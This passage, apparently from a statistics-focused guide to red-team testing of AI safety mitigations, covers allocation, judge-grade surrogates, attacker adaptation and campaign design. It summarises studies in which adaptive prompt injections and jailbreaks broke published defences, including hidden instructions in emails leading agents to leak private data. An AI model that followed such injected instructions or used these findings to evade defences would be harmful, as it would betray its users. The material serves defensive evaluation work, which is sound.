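Equal allocation needs more runs to reach the same precision. With budgets of 16 or more runs per question, those extra runs would add 14% to 43% to the time, so the asynchronous scheme was faster overall. With eight runs per question, the asynchronous scheme was slower. The measurements exclude grading time, and the researchers used simulated grades unrelated to how long a response took. The results therefore show that the scheme saves time at the larger budgets, but they don't test its protection against bias, which depends on the fixed identities.

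When experts take days to grade the pilot, a red team can generate second-stage responses while it waits and send them to experts only once the allocation is final. Responses that aren't needed under the final allocation are discarded, which wastes computing time but no expert time.

### Quick grades in place of expert verdicts

An automated judge can grade a response in seconds, so a team might use its grades to guide the test, or even to replace expert grades. Economists use early predictors in a similar way when an outcome arrives late, such as income ten years after a training programme. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (Kawato, 2026) combines this method with adaptive allocation.

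Kawato uses historical records of both the early outcomes and the late outcome to estimate the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome for people with given early outcomes and characteristics. The experiment records only the treatment and the early outcomes. The difference in the average index between the arms, weighted to the target population, estimates the effect on the late outcome.

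This requires that the treatment affect the late outcome only through the early ones, so that once the early outcomes and characteristics are known, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict it. The relationship between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the historical records as in the experiment. If these and some more routine conditions hold, the best allocation follows Neyman's rule, with the standard deviation of the index replacing that of the outcome. Errors in the historical data add a separate term to the variance, which more experimental runs can't reduce.

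Kawato tested the design on simulated shoppers who received coupons. Long-term spending depended mostly on repeat purchases, and the coupons changed the variability of immediate and repeat purchases in opposite directions. With 5,000 participants, an allocation based on the index reduced the variance of the estimated long-term effect by 13.1%, compared with representative sampling and equal arms. An allocation based on immediate purchases raised the variance by 9.8%, although both allocations used the same estimator. Choosing which shoppers to sample accounted for the whole reduction, since adapting only the split between arms raised the variance by 1.1%.

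For a red team, the early outcome is the judge's grade and the late outcome is the expert's verdict. The index is the share of past responses with a given grade that experts called harmful. The central assumption usually fails, because a judge's precision depends on how common harm is. With the judge described above, experts call 88.5% of flagged responses to reworded prompts harmful without the mitigation, but 67% with it. A team that applied the historical index to both arms would estimate an effect of −0.14 instead of −0.20.

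Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that a judge's score and an expert's verdict are parallel measurements of the same response. The mitigation changes the response, and the judge's score doesn't cause the harm in it. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the index is correct on average in each version of the system. A team can check this by comparing the index with expert verdicts on a small sample from each version.

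Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 chatbot prompts and five versions of a system, with GPT-5 as the expert. An index learned from the base version passed the check on three others, but its predictions for a deliberately unhelpful version were too high by 0.31 on average. When the index fails the check on a version, they either re-estimate it with data from that version or decline to report that version's score.

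In the reworded example, the index overstates the mitigated rate by 0.057. A check would need about 110 expert verdicts from the mitigated arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this error, so passing a smaller check is weak evidence that the index is accurate. A team that has collected the verdicts can use them to correct the estimate directly, as it would for any other judge error.

Quick grades are safer as a guide to allocation, because a poor guide makes a properly weighted final estimate less precise but does not bias it. If experts will eventually grade every run, the team should use the index to predict each cell's harmful-output rate p, then allocate by √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the expert's verdict. Kawato's rule uses the standard deviation of the index because he never observes the late outcome in his experiment.

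## When attackers respond to the system under test

A test that lasts for weeks gives attackers time to improve, which can cause three separate problems. If the allocation between arms changes while attacks are getting better, the arms can appear to differ when they don't. Correct weighting removes this false difference. If testers use what they learned on one version of the system against the other, their runs no longer compare two separate systems. Randomising whole campaigns prevents this carry-over. If attackers adapt to a mitigation after its release, its effect on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to the protection it gives, and measuring that protection requires a different kind of test.

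### Success rates that change during a test

Suppose a mitigation has no effect, but the red team's attacks improve during the test, raising the harmful-output rate in both arms from 0.1 in the first half to 0.3 in the second. Each half has 1,000 runs. The allocation rule splits the first 1,000 runs equally between the arms, then sends 80% of the second 1,000 to the mitigated arm.

| | With the mitigation | Without it |
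|---|---|---|
| First half, harmful / runs | 50 / 500 | 50 / 500 |
| Second half, harmful / runs | 240 / 800 | 60 / 200 |
| Both halves, harmful / runs | 290 / 1,300 | 110 / 700 |
| Raw rate | 0.223 | 0.157 |

The mitigation appears to raise the rate by 0.066, which is 3.7 times the usual standard error. This happens because the mitigated arm had more of its runs in the half of the test when attacks worked better. Time has the same effect here as stone size in the kidney-stone example. A longer test with the same pattern would only make the false result look more certain.

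The team can remove the error by dividing each harmful response by the known probability of assigning a run to that arm at the time, as the unbiased scores for adaptive sampling do. This gives 50/0.5 + 240/0.8 = 400 for the mitigated arm and 50/0.5 + 60/0.2 = 400 for the other, so both rates are 0.2 over 2,000 runs. Dividing by the mitigated arm's overall share of 65% would give 0.223 again. If the split changes only between batches, the team can also take the difference between the arms within each batch and average the differences, weighted by batch size.

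The uneven split still makes the estimate less precise. With differences taken within each half, its variance is 39% higher than with equal arms throughout. A paired design avoids both the bias and this loss of precision. It sends each prompt to both versions at the same time, so any change in the attacks affects both arms equally.

Pairing doesn't help if the effect itself changes. Suppose the effect on reworded requests shrinks from −0.20 to −0.10 halfway through the test, and the rule assigns 100 pairs to this stratum in the first half and 200 in the second. The average over all 300 pairs is −0.13, while the average of the two halves is −0.15. The effect at the end of the test, −0.10, is probably the best guide to the effect after release. A team that suspects drift should therefore report each period separately.

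The team can avoid some drift by writing all the prompts beforehand and sending them in random order within each stratum, so that the early prompts are typical of the later ones. Changes in the judge or the system can still cause drift.

### Testers who carry knowledge between runs

Weighting and pairing both assume that a run's outcome doesn't depend on which arms earlier runs were assigned to. Human testers violate this assumption whenever they learn from a response, and so do attack tools that store successful attacks and build on them.

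Suppose a trick raises a tester's success rate from 0.10 to 0.30 against either version of the system, but testers can discover it only on the unmitigated version, because the mitigation replaces the partial answers that reveal it with a standard refusal. Testers who see only the mitigated system succeed at a rate of 0.10. Those who see only the unmitigated system soon find the trick and succeed at a rate of 0.30, so the mitigation's effect is −0.20. If every tester instead alternates between the versions, they all find the trick and use it on both. Both rates are 0.30, and the estimated effect is zero.

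Assigning each run by a coin flip doesn't prevent this interference, because testers remember what they learned in earlier runs. Changing the order doesn't reliably prevent it either. If half the testers start with each version, those who start with the unmitigated system still carry the trick to the mitigated one, but no one carries it the other way, so the effects of the two orders don't cancel.

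The right answer would be zero if real attackers could practise on an unmitigated copy, for instance because the developer had released the model's weights. The threat model should therefore specify which versions attackers can use to develop their attacks. If they will see only the mitigated system, testers in the mitigated arm must also see only that system.

The independent unit is then the campaign, which is everything that one tester, or one team that shares notes, does against one version. A test of this kind could proceed as follows:

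1. Fix the number of campaigns and the number of attempts in each.
2. Match testers of similar skill in pairs, and flip a coin to decide which of the two gets the mitigated system.
3. Run both arms over the same period, with separate notes, accounts and discussion channels. If possible, don't tell testers which version they have.
4. Reset automated attack tools before every campaign, including their stored prompts and anything they have learned.
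5. Calculate one result per campaign, and compare the arms using these results.

### Counting campaigns instead of runs

The precision of such a test depends mainly on the number of campaigns. Suppose campaigns succeed on average in 30% of attempts without the mitigation and 10% with it, and campaigns' true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 in each arm. The standard errors below are for the difference between the arms.

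| Campaigns per arm | Runs per campaign | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 800 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 200 | 3,200 | 0.052 |
| 16 | 50 | 1,600 | 0.040 |
| 32 | 25 | 1,600 | 0.031 |

An analyst who treated the 800 runs in the first row as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.027, less than half the correct value. Making each campaign four times as long barely improves precision. Many short campaigns give the most precision per run, but a tester with 25 attempts learns less than one with 200, so shorter campaigns also represent a different kind of attacker.

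Matching testers by skill can reduce the standard error as much as recruiting more of them. If the results of matched campaigns have a correlation of 0.5, eight pairs give a standard error of 0.040, the same as 16 unmatched campaigns per arm.

With so few units, the normal approximation is doubtful, and a randomisation test is safer. It compares the observed difference with the differences that every other possible assignment of campaigns to arms would have produced. Six campaigns can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10, however large the difference. The test needs at least four campaigns per arm to reach the 5% level, or six pairs if the testers are matched. These are also far too few campaigns to estimate each arm's variance during the test, so the arms should get equal numbers of campaigns.

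### Attacks developed against the mitigation

Randomised campaigns can also measure a mitigation's effect when attackers adapt to it, which a fixed list of prompts cannot. With a fixed list, both versions of the system face the same attacks, usually developed against an older or unmitigated system. In a campaign, the attackers in each arm develop their attacks against the version they face, as they would after a release.

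Most recent evidence on the difference comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent follows them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5, which the company had trained to ignore such instructions. The table shows how often attackers obtained a user's private data. The figures for adapted attacks are for the strongest of three automated attacks.

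| Attacks | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% | −74 points |
| Adapted to each model, email task | 99.8% | 53.6% | −46 points |
| Adapted to each model, calendar task | 100% | 94.6% | −5 points |

Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests, they would have concluded that the new model was more robust than it is. The rows are not exactly comparable, because the fixed set covered more tools and more kinds of private data. Its attacks were also developed to work on Gemini 2.0, which favours the newer model in the same way as retesting only the prompts that once succeeded. The safety training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why it helped so much less in the last row. The last attack took fewer queries to find against the newer model (2,160) than against the older one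 (4,320).

The training was still useful against weaker attackers. Averaged over all three attacks and both tasks, the success rate fell by 47 points, and one of the attacks stopped working almost entirely. The models also differed in general capability, so none of these changes shows the effect of the safety training alone.

A larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), found the same problem in many kinds of defence. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate rose from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist injections, and was 71% against PIGuard, the most resistant of four injection detectors. In an online competition with over 500 participants,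 people broke every defence they were given. On a subset of the scenarios, they collectively succeeded in all cases, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%.

These results show that the defences can fail, but don't measure how much each one helps. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not study how much effort each defence adds for the attacker. They also warn against comparing the figures across defences, because they tested each one using the procedure from its original paper.

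*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reported a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It took the success rate of the best attack on each defence and averaged those rates across defences. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but the adaptive ones covered only 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so the selection may explain part of the gap.

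Nasr and colleagues broke three defences, including PIGuard, in 71% to 96% of cases, but attacks on the same defences succeeded at most 50% of the time in this study. The models and test cases differed, but so did the attackers, and an adaptive success rate always depends on the attacker's skill as well as the defence. Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make it stronger. In 8 of 24 comparisons by Shi and colleagues, attacks developed without the defence in place worked better. A low success rate can therefore mean a strong mitigation or weak attackers, so a report should state the attackers' access, budget and experience.

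Some defences hold up against adaptive attacks. The new defence proposed by He and colleagues kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%, although with 40 cases even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of 7%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine configurations, evolving its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks evolved from one another, so they provide less evidence than 15,000 independent attacks would. Software can also recognise a known secret more easily than harmful advice, so the result may not extend to the filters studied in most mitigation tests.

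### What persistence does to a lower rate

Attackers can keep trying even if they learn nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The next table shows the effect of a mitigation that halves p from 0.02 to 0.01.

| Attempts | Chance of success without it | Chance with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
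| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 27% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1% |

The mitigation does little to stop an attacker with 500 free attempts, but it doubles the average number of attempts needed for a success, from 50 to 100. That increase matters if each attempt costs money or risks a ban.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some targets are much easier than others. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, against strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk after many attempts, so a team has to measure it directly.

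Two systems with the same average success rate per attempt can differ greatly in how many prompts succeed over repeated attempts. If every prompt has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, about 87% of prompts succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If 2% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, only 2% succeed in 100 attempts. A milder effect of this kind appeared in the Llama 2 experiments of Chouldechova and colleagues. Making the sampling more random hardly changed the average success rate of a single attempt, but it raised the success rate over repeated attempts because many prompts with almost no chance of success gained a small one. A mitigation could likewise change the risk from persistent attackers without changing the average success rate per attempt.

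Anthropic has published results for repeated attack attempts with and without its safeguards. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

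The success rate of single attempts depends just as much on the setting and the attacker. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. These tests may have used different attackers from the earlier ones, so they don't show that the newer model is more vulnerable to attacks in coding tasks.

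Resistance has improved since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be 2.3%. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

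Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to err. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a judge has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 independent harmless responses. An attack tool that optimizes for the judge's score can cause even more false alarms, because it may learn to fool the judge instead of the system. Nasr and colleagues saw automated graders fail in this way and checked all their attacks by hand. People should review every claimed success and a sample of the apparent failures.

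### Allocation rules for arbitrary sequences

Most of the adaptive methods in the earlier sections assume that outcomes in a stratum keep the same distribution throughout the test, but some newer methods drop this assumption. *CLIP-OGD* (Dai, Gradu and Harshaw, 2023) treats both potential outcomes of every unit as fixed before the experiment and only the choice of arm as random. The outcomes can come in any order, so success rates may rise, fall or jump.

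Their method, Clip-OGD, decides how to split a sequence of runs between two arms. Let pₜ be the probability that run t goes to the mitigated arm. The estimator divides each outcome by the probability of its arm, as in the drift example. The part of its variance that depends on how run t is split is then proportional to

fₜ(p) = yₜ(1)²/p + yₜ(0)²/(1 − p),

where yₜ(1) and yₜ(0) are the grades with and without the mitigation. The Neyman regret over T runs is

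R = Σₜ fₜ(pₜ) − minₚ Σₜ fₜ(p).

Regret compares the probabilities the rule used with the single probability that would have been best for the whole test in hindsight. Dividing the expected regret by T² gives the extra variance of the estimate relative to that single probability.

In the drift example, 100 of the first 1,000 prompts and 300 of the second 1,000 are harmful in each arm. The first sum is 100/0.5 + 100/0.5 + 300/0.8 + 300/0.2 = 2,275. An equal split throughout would give 1,600, the lowest value for any fixed split. The regret is 675, and the extra variance is 675/2,000², or 0.00017. If the mitigation changes no prompt's outcome, the equal split has a variance of 0.0004, so the shift to 80% raised the variance by 42%.

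Clip-OGD tries to keep the regret small by adjusting the probability after every run:

1. Start with p = 1/2.
2. After each grade, estimate the slope of fₜ at the current p. For yes/no grades, the estimate is 0 after a harmless response, −1/p³ after a harmful response in the mitigated arm, and 1/(1 − p)³ after a harmful response in the other arm.
3. Subtract the slope, multiplied by a step size of 1/√T, from p.
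4. If the result is too close to 0 or 1, move it to the nearest allowed value. The allowed range starts at exactly 1/2 and slowly widens.

After each harmful response, the sampler assigns more of the following runs to the arm that produced it. The expected regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of runs, T, so the percentage by which the variance exceeds that of the best fixed split shrinks roughly as 1/√T. A team would need about four times as many runs to halve that percentage.

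Short tests gain little from this method. In a test of 1,200 runs, a single harmful response at p = 1/2 would change p by 0.23 if the limits allowed it, and the limits at run 100 (0.23 and 0.77) are wide enough. As a result, p would swing back and forth for much of the test. In simulations based on an insurance experiment with small businesses in Egypt, Clip-OGD needed about 4,000 participants to match an equal split.

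Clip-OGD's advantage appeared when Dai and colleagues swapped the two potential outcomes of the first 100 participants. Its variance hardly changed, but a two-stage plug-in rule became worse than an equal split, even in large samples. The two-stage rule used a pilot of at most about 25 participants, all from the unrepresentative first 100. Dai and colleagues also prove that a longer pilot does not always solve this problem, because it can be unrepresentative of some sequences too.

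Later methods either use more information about each unit or make stronger assumptions, and only the stronger assumptions make regret grow much more slowly. The next table gives regret on the same scale as above, omitting slowly growing factors.

| Method | Assumption about outcomes | Regret over T runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-OGD, from Dai and colleagues | Any fixed sequence, within broad limits on size | √T |
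| *Sigmoid-FTRL* | The same, with d known features of each unit | √(dT) |
| Noarov, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design* | Fixed sequence, with no unit near zero in both arms | log T |
| Neopane, Ramdas and Singh (2024), in *Logarithmic Neyman Regret for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect* | Independent draws from one population | log T |

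*Sigmoid-FTRL* uses the features to predict outcomes, so its benchmark is more precise than Clip-OGD's. It also replaces the hard limits on the probability with a smooth penalty. The paper proves that no adaptive design can improve on the √T rate for every sequence that meets its assumptions.

The faster rates are of limited use to red teams. The assumption of Noarov and colleagues fails for any prompt that is harmless in both arms, as most plain requests are. Recoding the grades as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1 would satisfy the assumption, but it would make the variance of the best fixed split about 12 times as large in the reworded stratum. The method of Neopane and colleagues doesn't allow for drift.

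All four methods adjust only the split between arms, and in the three-stratum example the best split reduced the variance by just 3%. A red team that can pair its runs has little use for them. They suit a developer testing a filter on a long stream of live traffic, where each conversation goes through one version and nobody controls the order.

Designing a tool to find as many successful attacks as possible works against estimating the mitigation's average effect precisely. Dai and colleagues prove that rules that reliably assign more runs to the arm with higher outcomes must estimate the effect poorly for some sequences. If such a rule's shortfall in total outcomes grows as √T, where T is the number of runs, the standard error can shrink as slowly as T^(−1/4), so halving it would take 16 times as many runs.

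### Why the guarantee excludes attackers who react

The proofs require the outcomes of every run to be fixed before the test starts. This allows for attackers who improve on their own schedule, even if their success rates change abruptly, but not for attackers whose next prompt depends on which arm handled the last one. With such attackers, the outcomes of run 50 would depend on the first 49 assignments. *Sigmoid-FTRL* explicitly assumes that units don't affect one another, and Dai and colleagues leave interference to future work.

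Testers can find the trick only on the unmitigated system, but once a mixed test has revealed it, every later prompt is equally likely to succeed in either arm. An estimated effect close to zero is then correct for the prompts in that test. But if every run had gone to the mitigated system, nobody would have found the trick, and the harmful-output rate would have stayed at 0.10. The regret also loses its meaning, because its benchmark assumes the same prompts, and a different split would have produced different ones.

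Even when attackers adapt only by resending prompts that worked, outcomes depend on earlier assignments. Suppose separate attackers send reworded requests to each version and succeed at rates of 0.30 without the mitigation and 0.10 with it, and the intraclass correlation is 0.5 in both arms. In a second round, they resend every prompt that succeeded and replace the rest with new ones. A prompt that succeeded once succeeds again with probability 0.65 without the mitigation and 0.55 with it. The overall rates become 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.405 and 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.145. The effect has grown from −0.20 to −0.26, although neither version has changed. The new figure is correct for attackers who reuse their successes, but it describes a different population of prompts from the original one.

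### A mixed design

A team can split its budget between a fixed test and a set of campaigns. For the fixed test, it writes the prompts in advance, shuffles them within each stratum and sends each one to both versions of the system at the same time. The team can safely adapt its allocation among strata because no prompt depends on an earlier result. This test estimates the average effect on the stated population of prompts.

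In these campaigns, attackers adapt to the system's responses. The team runs the same number of campaigns against each version of the system, with and without the mitigation, and gives attackers the same number of attempts and the same information. For each version, the team reports the average success rate, the share of campaigns with at least one success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts (if the budget allows that many), and the number of attempts before the first success. The confidence intervals treat each campaign, rather than each run, as one observation.

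Suppose the team has 1,200 runs and spends 800 on the fixed test and 400 on 16 campaigns of 25 attempts each. With the ideal paired allocation, the standard error of the average effect rises from 0.0094 to 0.0115. Under the success rates assumed earlier, the campaigns have a standard error of about 0.062, so they can reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 or more. A team that needs to detect smaller differences between reactive attackers has to recruit more testers.

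The two results should stay separate unless the threat model specifies what share of attacks will come from attackers who adapt. Prompts discovered in the campaigns should stay out of the current fixed test, because adding them would change its population partway through. The team can save them for the next release and rerun them against both versions.
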